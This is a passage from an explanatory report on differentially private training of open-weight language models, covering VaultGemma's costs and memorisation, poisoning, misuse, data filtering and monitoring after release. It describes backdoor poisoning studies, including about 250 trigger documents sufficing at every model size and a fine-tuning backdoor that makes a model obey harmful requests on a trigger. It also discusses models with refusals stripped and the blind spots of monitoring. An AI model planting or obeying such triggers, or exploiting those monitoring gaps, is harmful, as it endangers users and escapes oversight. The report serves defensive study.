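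To protect all of a person's records together, a developer has to know which records belong to that person. A company that trains a model on messages from its own app could group them by account and clip each user's combined contribution. Text from the open web isn't labeled this way. Even with labels, a group chat belongs to several people, and it may contain secrets about someone who didn't write any of it.

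A larger unit of privacy requires more noise to reach the same epsilon, so developers have a reason to choose a small unit. Two models with an epsilon of 2 can give very different protection if one developer used a sequence as the unit and the other used a person.

### Conclusions about people outside the data

Suppose a model learns from medical records that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer then charges a smoker more. The smoker is worse off, but this would have happened even if the developer had left out his record. Differential privacy does not count this as leakage, because the model learned a fact about smokers in general.

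Dwork and Moni Naor found in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that a useful database can threaten the privacy even of someone who is not in it, if an attacker has the right background information. Differential privacy therefore measures only the extra risk a person takes on by being in the data.

A language model can cause this kind of harm when it guesses writers' ages or home towns from their choice of words. It can do this from general patterns in how different people write, without any record of a particular writer. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it is designed to let the model learn general patterns.

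A general pattern is harder to separate from a private fact when the group is small. If four members of a family have the same inherited disease, a model that learns about the family's disease has learned something about each member. With an epsilon of 2 per person, the simple bound for the whole family is 8, which would allow the model to learn about the disease.

### What data-protection bodies accept

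In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025), which advises organisations on how to judge claims about differential privacy, including in machine learning. One of its examples is a seller who guarantees that nobody could identify a person in a database. Differential privacy alone cannot justify that guarantee, because an epsilon above zero still lets an attacker learn something.

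NIST's 2023 draft shows the points to check as a pyramid, with epsilon at the top and exposure during data collection at the base. This order is useful for published models too, because even a very small epsilon protects people only against what others can learn from the weights. The raw training data remains on the developer's servers, where an intruder could steal it.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, applies to a model's weights only if they count as personal data, so it does not apply to anonymous weights. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. It left national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

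For a model to count as anonymous, the chance that someone could extract a person's data directly from it must be insignificant for everyone in the training data, and so must the chance that someone could get that data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider every means of obtaining the data that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

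This test is harder to pass with open weights. The EDPB contrasts an internal model, which only employees can access, with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods. Authorities may therefore expect different levels of testing for the two. The EDPB also warns that controls on a model's outputs may not reduce the risk from someone with direct access to the model.

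The EDPB lists differential privacy among the techniques that authorities should look for, but it treats no single technique as conclusive and sets no epsilon or privacy unit. In some ways differential privacy fits the test well. Its guarantee covers every record instead of an average, and Cooper and colleagues found that an average can hide a book that a model has memorised almost completely. The guarantee also covers future attacks, whereas the EDPB points out that tests against known attacks are evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

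The privacy unit is the weak point, because the law protects people, and a guarantee for token sequences does not settle whether the risk is insignificant for someone whose address appears on a dozen pages. A developer would have to show how its unit relates to people, and probably test whether attackers can recover repeated information. Authorities would also have to decide how small epsilon must be. A risk is hard to call insignificant if the guarantee alone would let an attacker go from 50% to 88% sure that someone's record was in the data.

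The decision also affects companies that download the model. If the weights still contain personal data, the EDPB expects a company that uses them to check appropriately that the developer did not process that data unlawfully. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous and that running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its use, even if the training was unlawful. The developer remains responsible for the training because it handled personal data then, however little can be recovered from the weights.

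## What does differentially private training cost, and does it stop memorisation?

Training with differential privacy takes more computing power and produces a smaller, less capable model. VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained this way, scores about as well on standard tests as a model from 2019. Its privacy guarantee makes it extremely unlikely to repeat a distinctive passage that occurred in only one training sequence, but it can still repeat passages that occurred many times.

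### Why noise calls for large batches and small models

DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of σ × *C* to every number in a batch's total gradient, where *C* is the clipping limit. It then divides the result by the batch size *B*, which shrinks the noise as well. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, call the noise that remains the noise-batch ratio. If *C* is 1, then

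noise-batch ratio = σ / *B*

A larger batch lowers this ratio but does not shrink the useful part of the gradient in the same way, because averaging preserves changes that many examples share.

VaultGemma had a σ of about 0.614 and an expected batch of 517,989 examples, so the ratio of σ to batch size was about 1.2 millionths. But the noise affects each of a billion weights, and its total length grows with the square root of their number. For VaultGemma the noise had a length of about 0.04, while the average of the clipped gradients could have a length of at most 1. With a batch of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would have had a length of about 19, making it far larger than the gradient.

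Large batches use up computing power. McKenna and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in training as

6 × *M* × *B* × *S* × *T*

where *M* is the number of weights, *S* the number of tokens in each example and *T* the number of steps. A developer with a fixed budget who raises *B* has to lower something else, and it usually pays to lower *M*. With 10²² operations, the best size was about 100 million weights with differential privacy and about 10 billion without it.

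The formula doesn't include the extra memory or computation that DP-SGD needs. Ordinary training needs only the combined gradient of a batch, but DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately. According to *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD*, some software stores all these gradients, which takes a lot of memory, and other software saves memory by calculating them more than once.

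### What more computing power can buy

To find out how these trade-offs interact, McKenna and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at 18 noise-batch ratios and without noise. They recorded each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicted hidden words in a text. They used these results to estimate the lowest loss a developer could reach with a given amount of computing power and data and a given epsilon.

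Suppose a developer has one text sequence from each of 100 million people and wants to train a model with an epsilon of 1. More computing power lowers the loss until about 10²⁰ operations, when the best model has 114 million weights. Beyond that, more computing power barely lowers the loss, whereas in ordinary training it keeps helping even at the largest scales.

This limit exists because bigger batches use each person's text more often. The developer then has to raise σ to keep the same epsilon, and eventually σ grows almost as fast as the batch. Data from more people would help, because each person's text would appear in a smaller share of the batches. Accepting a larger epsilon would also help, because it allows less noise. But neither helps much unless the developer can also train with bigger batches.

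Differentially private training calls for many more training tokens per weight than ordinary training, even when the privacy guarantee is very weak. A common rule for ordinary models is 20 tokens per weight. For an epsilon between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between 1,000 and 100,000. With an epsilon of 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio was still closer to the one for an epsilon of 1 than to 20.

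Well-chosen settings recover some of the loss. In one comparison, a model with settings taken from the scaling laws did about as well as the best of three models with more conventional settings and five times as much computing power. Private training still takes a lot of data and computing power. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a model with a billion weights well could take data from a billion people, an epsilon of about 10 and 10²³ operations. They note that without differential privacy, earlier scaling laws would suggest a model with about 20 billion weights, trained on 2 billion examples.

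These estimates come from small models that fill in missing words rather than write new text as a chatbot does. All the experiments used batches of 1,024 examples, and the researchers inferred the effect of larger batches from the noise-batch ratio. VaultGemma was a test of whether the approach works at a larger scale.

### VaultGemma's training and test scores

Google published VaultGemma's weights in September 2025. The model has 1 billion weights, and Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2 27B (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma* technical report, 2025).

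Google cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and treated each as one record. It chose this short length partly so that it could use larger batches. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's own AI chips. The expected batch size was 517,989 sequences, so the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through the data. This is around 53,000 tokens per weight. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction from an updated version of the scaling laws, which is good evidence that these laws work for text-writing models of this size.

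The guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2.0 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The delta is less strict than it looks, because it should ideally be well below one divided by the number of records. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, which puts delta slightly above that threshold. McKenna and colleagues describe a delta of about this relative size as a common choice.

Google compared VaultGemma with its ordinary Gemma 3 1B and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

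| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

In Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say the model performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the gap is closer to six years.

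VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which depends on knowing particular facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness more closely in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had several models write the text of Wikipedia articles from the titles. Another AI model then split each text into claims and checked them against the real article.

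On 231 science topics, the automated checker found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many weights, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was trained before any of the Wikipedia articles on these topics were written. VaultGemma probably trained on those articles but scored about the same. On articles about AI, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%. In a related test, the checker's verdicts often differed from those of human reviewers, but VaultGemma scored lower than the other Gemma models on every set of articles.

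Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, to see how often a fact must appear for a model to learn it. Without noise, GPT-2 learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With an epsilon of 30, the fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with an epsilon of 13 or less, GPT-2 did not learn it even then. These thresholds do not carry over to VaultGemma, which answers some trivia questions correctly despite an epsilon of 2, because its huge dataset and batches made the noise much smaller in relative terms. But the experiment helps explain VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score. DP-SGD makes an obscure fact about a mineral hard to learn for much the same reason as someone's phone number, which is that few training examples support either.

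### Does VaultGemma memorise its training data?

Google tested for memorisation with about a million samples from across the training data. It gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of each sample and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when Google allowed differences of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model showed some detectable memorisation in this test.

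In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) suspected that random samples would miss the passages a model is most likely to memorise. They took 15,000 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, an open collection of training text. Each 100-token passage appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first half was always followed by the same second half. The benchmark excluded passages whose second half was repetitive or appeared in the first half. After conversion to VaultGemma's tokens, 14,460 passages remained.

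| Model | Exact match, one try | Within 10%, one try | Exact match, five tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | Not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | Not reported |

VaultGemma repeated about 30% fewer passages than Gemma 2 2B. Some of this difference may come from Gemma 2 2B's larger size, because larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 is closer to VaultGemma in size and also repeated more passages than VaultGemma, but Meta trained it on different data.

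Both teams' results fit the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. If a random string appears in only one sequence, a model trained without that sequence would have almost no chance of producing the string. With an epsilon of 2, training on the sequence can multiply this chance by at most 7.4, and delta adds about one in nine billion. Google's result is therefore expected, at least for distinctive text that occurs once.

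The limit weakens as a passage recurs. Google counted repeated sequences as separate records, and its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. One of the strings that VaultGemma completed was a SHA-1 hash, which is practically impossible to guess. If the hash had been in only five sequences, the simple rule for repeated records would put the chance of VaultGemma completing it at less than one in two million. With 13 sequences, the rule no longer excludes anything, and two documents containing the hash, sampled seven times each, would have been enough to reach that number. If Google's guarantee is correct, the hash was almost certainly in more than five sequences.

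Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many training sequences. Google's random samples seem to have included very little text of this kind. If 100 of the million samples had been as easy to extract as those of Diwan and colleagues, Google should have found about eight matches. Other differences between the tests may also have affected the results.

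Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, because Google has not published that data. They counted repetitions in the Pile, and the counts in Google's data may be very different. A model can sometimes complete a passage it never trained on, if it has learned from similar text.

Diwan and colleagues' evidence about personal data is weaker. They sent VaultGemma 200 prompts asking for contact details of people with common first names, such as Sarah or Michael, and matched two of the answers to real people through web searches. In the example they describe, the model gave a council employee's full name, employer and an email address that exists, but they confirmed only the country code of the phone number. Some matches could be coincidences, and they did not report the same test on an ordinary model. They say the result is not calibrated evidence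 of memorisation.

### Differential privacy only during fine-tuning

A less demanding approach is to use DP-SGD only to fine-tune an ordinary pretrained model on private data, such as a company's chat messages from customers. The model has already learned grammar and how conversations work, so it has less to learn from the noisy gradients.

Pretraining can make a privately trained model much more accurate. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) cites results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Without pretraining, the best model with an epsilon of 8 got 39.4% of the images right. A model pretrained on 4 billion images from the web got 86.8% with an epsilon of only 1.

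Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private, because the guarantee does not protect anyone in the pretraining data. Web text can include sensitive personal information. A researcher may have posted contact details so that readers could ask about a paper, or someone may have uploaded another person's details without that person's knowledge. If the model leaks this information, the developer can only reply that it did not consider the data worth protecting.

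One solution would be to pretrain only on carefully selected text or data whose owners have agreed to this use. Tramèr and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether that would work as well. They also doubt that current tests show how useful private fine-tuning is, because the "private" data often resembles the pretraining data. For example, every category in CIFAR-10, a popular image test, also appears in ImageNet. Medical records may have much less in common with the web. They also worry that large models force people to send private data to a cloud company, but this is less serious for open weights if the user has suitable hardware.

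JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, tested the method on its own private code (Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues, 2026, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*). It fine-tuned Mellum, a code-completion model with 4 billion weights, with an epsilon of about 30. On the ranking measure that Hayes and colleagues used, where guessing gives 50%, a membership inference attack scored 90.1% against the ordinary fine-tuned model and 60.6% against the differentially private one. On three measures of quality, the differentially private model kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

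The comparison does not isolate the effect of differential privacy, because the private model was trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million. An epsilon of 30 is also too high to give a useful theoretical guarantee, so the only evidence of protection comes from testing one attack. The researchers assumed the attacker did not have the weights, so an openly released model may be less well protected than the result suggests. JetBrains did not deploy the model.

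Private fine-tuning may work less well for teaching a model new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that included AI topics newer than its original training data. The automated checker rated 32.9% of the original model's claims about those topics as supported, compared with 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, the figure was 33.8% at an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% at an epsilon of 8. The drop from 37.7% to 33.8% could be chance, but at an epsilon of 8 the model had apparently learned nothing useful about the new topics. Code completion may be less affected because it relies more on patterns that recur across many files.

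How much a fine-tuned model leaks may also depend on its pretraining data. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, attacked versions of Pythia 1B, a small open model, after private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 8. On average, their strongest attack scored 78% on the same ranking measure when the private data resembled the pretraining data, and 73% when it did not. But the pattern reversed when they fine-tuned only the model's last layer.

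In their results with an epsilon of 0.1, the attack averaged 61% to 64%, but a correct guarantee should hold it to about 55% if the members are a random selection. Something other than the private model may have helped the attack, so the difference between similar and dissimilar data is weak evidence.

### Duplicates, filters and synthetic data

Removing duplicates from the training data targets the text that models memorise most easily. Diwan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ordinary models almost never memorise or reveal text that occurs once. Deduplication gives no formal guarantee and can miss copies that differ slightly. It works well alongside DP-SGD, because a guarantee for each sequence protects a person better when their details appear in fewer sequences. Google partly did the opposite with VaultGemma by sampling documents from better sources several times.

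A developer can also filter out personal data before training. OpenAI built Privacy Filter for this purpose, and it marks names, addresses, passwords and five other kinds of information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tackles a bad habit people have when interacting with AI* (2026) reported OpenAI's own figures from a standard test. Of what the filter marked, 94.04% was personal data, and it found 98.04% of the personal data in the test. At that rate, it would miss almost 20,000 of every million personal details.

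OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and does worse on text in languages other than English, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text*. If the filter misses someone's name in one document, it may well miss it in others too, in which case the model trains on the name repeatedly. A person can also be identifiable from a description that contains none of the eight kinds of information, and OpenAI does not promise that filtered text is legally anonymous.

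Data filtering and differential privacy can be combined. The model card on Hugging Face's *vaultgemma 1b* page lists both DP-SGD and the data filters from Gemma 2.

Synthetic data can carry a formal privacy guarantee. A developer fine-tunes a generator on private records with DP-SGD, uses it to produce artificial records, and trains the final model on those. The final training needs no added noise, because anything made from a differentially private model keeps that model's guarantee. The limits of the privacy unit also apply to the synthetic data, and the generator's pretraining data remains unprotected.

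The synthetic records may contain more mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues tested fine-tuned models on writing whole articles, which is close to how a developer would generate synthetic text. Articles from the versions trained with differential privacy contained more false claims and tended to repeat the same errors. Another model trained on this text could learn those errors.

### Use by developers of open models

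Nobody seems to have pretrained a larger language model with differential privacy since VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk (Sinha, 2026), still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale, and was mainly about protecting the data that companies use for fine-tuning. Developers of the leading open-weight models do not appear to have reported using differential privacy in pretraining.

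The test scores suggest that a developer competing on ability has little commercial reason to use differentially private training, which could set its model back by years. Using it would also be a technical risk, because GLM-5.3 has about 750 times as many weights as VaultGemma and nobody has published evidence that the scaling laws hold at that size.

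## Does differential privacy help against theft, poisoning or misuse?

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, and it does little against misuse. It can make poisoning harder, but its guarantee covers only a handful of bad records, fewer than the few hundred that may be enough for an attack. Removing dangerous documents before training is a better defence against misuse, at least until a user supplies the information they contained.

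### One control for six threats

RAND recommends differential privacy in one of its security controls for model weights: "Encrypt model weights and apply differential privacy techniques during model training." RAND lists the control against six threats, two of which are forms of theft.

| Threat | What the attacker does | Which half of the control helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model theft and model stealing | Copies the weights, or rebuilds the model from its answers | Encryption, against copying before publication |
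| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model | Differential privacy |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | Differential privacy |
| Data poisoning | Plants bad records in the training data | Differential privacy, if there are few of them |
| Input manipulation | Writes an input that makes the model go wrong | Neither |

RAND also lists several controls that use encryption without differential privacy as defenses against theft and tampering, but not against inversion, membership inference, data poisoning or input manipulation. The case for protection against those four attacks therefore has to rest on differential privacy.

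Differential privacy was designed to limit inversion and membership inference attacks, although it does not prevent them altogether. RAND also justifies the control by saying that it "ensures training data integrity", which is too strong. Differential privacy cannot keep bad records out of the data, and at best limits their effect on the model.

A company can benefit from both parts of RAND's advice if it keeps its model private. Publishing the weights means giving up the encryption, so a developer who does this needs to know what the other part does on its own.

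### Theft

Differential privacy doesn't protect a model's weights against theft. DP-SGD adds noise during training, and the finished weights are ordinary numbers that anyone who has them can read, copy and run, as people do with VaultGemma. The noise makes the model less capable, but a stolen copy works exactly as well as the original.

It also does not stop someone from training a new model on the original's answers. The new model would even inherit the privacy guarantee.

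Differential privacy can limit one consequence of a model's theft, but it doesn't prevent the theft. If a hospital uses it to train a model on patient records and someone steals the model, the thief can learn less about any single patient than from an ordinary model.

### How far the guarantee limits poisoning

An attacker can poison a model by planting documents where the developer is likely to collect them, such as on public web pages. Differential privacy makes the results of training, including a backdoor, less likely to depend on any single record.

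Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, give the general formula for several records. Suppose training on clean data would produce a certain backdoor with probability *p*. If the attacker changes *k* records, the probability is at most

e^(kε) × *p* + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For a trigger that no model would learn by chance, *p* is practically zero, so only the second part matters. With the epsilon of 2 and delta of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ in Google's *VaultGemma* report, the probability of a backdoor is at most 0.8% for ten poisoned sequences. This limit rises to 6% for 11 sequences and 46% for 12, and for 13 the formula gives no limit.

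Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs when the developer does not use differential privacy. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. This was meant to make the model write normally until it saw the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

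The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the extra data did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them would fill at least 410 of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. That is more than 30 times the number at which its guarantee stops limiting an attack. With the same delta, epsilon would have to be below about 0.05 for the formula to set any limit on an attack of this size.

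A rough calculation shows why the protection fades as the number of poisoned sequences grows. VaultGemma's training used each sequence about four times, and each use could move the batch's total gradient by at most the clipping limit *C*. Over 100,000 steps, the noise in any one direction adds up to about 0.614 × √100,000 × *C*, or 194 × *C*. A single sequence contributes at most 4 × *C*, far less than the noise. But 410 sequences that all moved the gradient in the same direction would contribute 1,640 × *C*, over eight times the noise. This is the best case for the attacker, since real gradients would not align perfectly.

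Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and did not find out whether these would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. More training on clean data slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

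### Experiments with poisoned data

An attack can still fail when the formula no longer rules it out. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023) tested this on image models in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*. They put a small patch in the corner of some training images from one class and labelled them as another. When they poisoned half of one CIFAR-10 class, an ordinary model misclassified 98.1% of patched test images as the attacker wanted.

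They then poisoned only 10% of the class and trained with DP-SGD. At an epsilon of 2, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time. The model classified 88.7% of clean images correctly, compared with 91.2% for the ordinary model. The attack succeeded more often when more images were poisoned.

Ten percent of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images, far too many for the formula to give any protection, so something other than the formal guarantee must have helped. One possible reason is that Razmi and colleagues trained only the last part of a model that had already learned from clean images, which left the attacker less to influence.

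Clipping is another likely reason differential privacy can help against poisoning. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and its defences, poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, and the gradients point in different directions. Clipping limits their size, and the added noise obscures the difference in direction.

Oprea and Jagielski tried to separate the two effects. They trained simple models to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and attacked a chosen image by adding five mislabelled copies of it to the training data. They first used a form of differential privacy that adds noise without clipping gradients. The attack typically raised the error on the chosen image about nine times as much in these models as in ordinary ones at an epsilon of 2, and about 27 times as much at an epsilon of 0.5. The noise itself caused some of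 this error, since the images easiest to attack were also those the private models most often got wrong.

They then tried clipping without noise, which gives no privacy guarantee. At three of the four clipping limits, it protected the chosen image better than ordinary training in 45% to 60% of cases. This modest benefit supports their conclusion that the protection comes from the training method rather than from differential privacy itself. A developer worried only about poisoning might therefore get some of the benefit from clipping alone, without adding noise that makes the model worse.

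There is less evidence for text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* that their method reduced or even eliminated the effect of poisoning attacks with a small loss of accuracy, but they tested only text classifiers. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model pretrained with differential privacy. One such model, VaultGemma, can complete a hash that must have recurred in its training data, which suggests that a model could learn an attacker's trigger despite the noise if the attacker repeated it often enough.

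None of this protects a downloader from a backdoor that someone adds to the weights after training.

### Input manipulation

In input manipulation, the attacker changes the input to a trained model rather than its training data. For example, a spammer might replace a few words in a message with synonyms to get it past a filter. DP-SGD offers no guarantee against this because it only limits how much each training record can affect the model.

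Researchers have also used the mathematics of differential privacy for a separate defence, which treats the words of an input as the records. The program adds randomness when it makes a prediction, so that changing up to a set number of words can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^ε. Suppose ε is 0.4 and a filter gives "spam" a probability of 70% and "not spam" 30%. Changes within the word limit could lower the first to no less than 47% and raise the second to no more than 45%. "Spam" would remain the more likely answer, so the filter's decision is certified against all such changes.

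*Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method of this kind called WordDP, which certifies the robustness of text classifiers against attackers who swap words for synonyms. It does not protect the training data, and a developer could use it with a model trained in the ordinary way.

Such certificates would help little against misuse of an open chatbot. A user trying to get around a model's refusals can rewrite the whole prompt, and a chatbot writes long answers instead of choosing between two labels. The randomness is also part of the software that runs the model, so anyone with the weights can leave it out.

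### Misuse

Differential privacy makes it hard for a model to learn something that appears in only one record, but most dangerous knowledge appears in many. If hundreds of papers and textbooks describe a method for growing a virus, the model can learn the method without depending on any one of them.

VaultGemma contains less knowledge than comparable models, which may make it less useful to a criminal. But the loss includes harmless knowledge, and it is smaller when the user can try several times. Ramesh and colleagues used models to write more than one article on each science topic. In the best article on each topic, an automated checker found support for an average of 65.2% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 72.7% for the ordinary Gemma 3 1B. A user would still need some way to tell which article was best.

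A dangerous detail that occurs in only one document is an exception, because private training would probably keep the model from learning it. But a developer who knows about the document can simply remove it.

### Removing dangerous documents before training

Data filtering works by subject, so it can remove a topic no matter how many documents discuss it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on knowledge related to biological weapons, by training several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some with filtered data and some without.

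The filter had two stages. The first searched for words from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 papers on risky areas of biology. About 92% of documents contained too few of these words to need more checking. In the second stage, a small model trained on labelled examples checked whether each flagged document was really about the dangerous topics. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model.

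The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training data. Another version used the second stage for the last 50 billion tokens, where it removed 4.96% of documents instead of 9.36%.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, so they left out questions that other models could guess without reading them. They also used a version that did not show the model the choices together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

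The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected only by post-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

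But the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the researchers acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be a bigger obstacle. The public dataset and test they used cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

The clearest weakness of filtering appeared when the models could look up the answer. O'Brien and colleagues used an AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant summary.

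Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal calculations, made the models worse at using such information. But none of them withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds less danger when its user can already find the information by searching. This is less reassuring if the user has the right papers but needs help understanding them.

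They also added false information about biological weapons to the training data, hoping to make the missing facts harder to learn. This was not clearly better than filtering alone, and sometimes the models' scores on the dangerous topics went up.

All these results come from fairly weak models answering factual questions. The researchers did not test whether the models could help someone carry out laboratory work. Casper and colleagues add that the filter removed many harmless documents, and that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, would need stricter filtering.

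Filtering also seems to work less well for behaviour than for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. They suggest that a model may need examples of such behaviour in its training data to recognise and refuse it, whereas precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

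Hacking may be an especially hard case. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skills that are closely tied to defensive ones. A model that had never seen how attackers exploit software flaws might also be worse at helping programmers find and fix them.

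## What can be monitored once people run the model themselves?

Nobody can see every use of an open-weight model. Filtering the training data limits what a model knows but doesn't show the developer how people use it after release. Traces of that use appear on model hubs, at companies that run models or rent out machines, in the logs of organisations that use the models, and in the aftermath of attacks. Most available measurements come from public uploads, which show much more about what people make from a model than about what they do with it.

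### Who can see what

| Observer | What it can see | When | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model hub | Downloads, uploads, model cards and the accounts behind them | Continuously | What happens to a file after someone downloads it |
| Inference provider | Prompts, answers, accounts and payments | At every request, if it keeps logs | Use on other machines, and what customers do with the answers |
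| Cloud company | Who rents a machine, for how long, and how hard the machine works | Continuously, mostly for billing | Usually, which model is running and what people ask it |
| Organisation that deploys a model | Its own users' requests, errors and complaints | As often as it chooses to look | Everyone else's use |
| Victims and investigators | Malware, abusive images, fraudulent messages | After the harm | Often, which model the offender used |

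A hub's download counter is a poor guide to the number of users. One company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers with it, while a badly configured server may download the same files every time it starts. The count also excludes copies shared over BitTorrent or on a memory stick. The hub has no record of derivatives that people don't upload to it. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, warned that unpublished modifications may be difficult to monitor.

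Casper and colleagues write that hubs can struggle to find and remove even publicly uploaded models that break their rules, because there are so many models, their architectures differ, and new ones keep arriving.

An inference provider can monitor use most closely, because the prompts pass through its machines. But it may promise customers not to keep them, or have commercial reasons not to interfere. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models. Venice commissioned a version of a Mistral model with most of its refusals removed, and reported that the model refused only 2.2% of requests. A provider that advertises uncensored models has little reason to treat a request that others would refuse as a warning sign.

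A cloud company knows its customers' payment details and can see that a rented GPU is working at full load. The load looks much the same whether the model is translating a novel or writing malware. On a machine with a trusted execution environment, the hardware that could protect a developer's weights also hides the customer's activity from the cloud company. After an attack, the company can still help investigators who have a machine's address find out who rented it.

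The size of the model partly determines how many of these observers could notice anything. In 10a Labs' data, 41% of the entries had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. Running a model as large as GLM-5.3 usually requires rented machines or an inference provider. The most capable open models are therefore harder to use in complete privacy, except for a government or company with its own data centre.

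### What organisations learn from their own logs

A hospital that runs an open model for its staff can log every request, so it can see as much of that use as any host could. But there is no agreed way to use the logs yet. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, describes the problems. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

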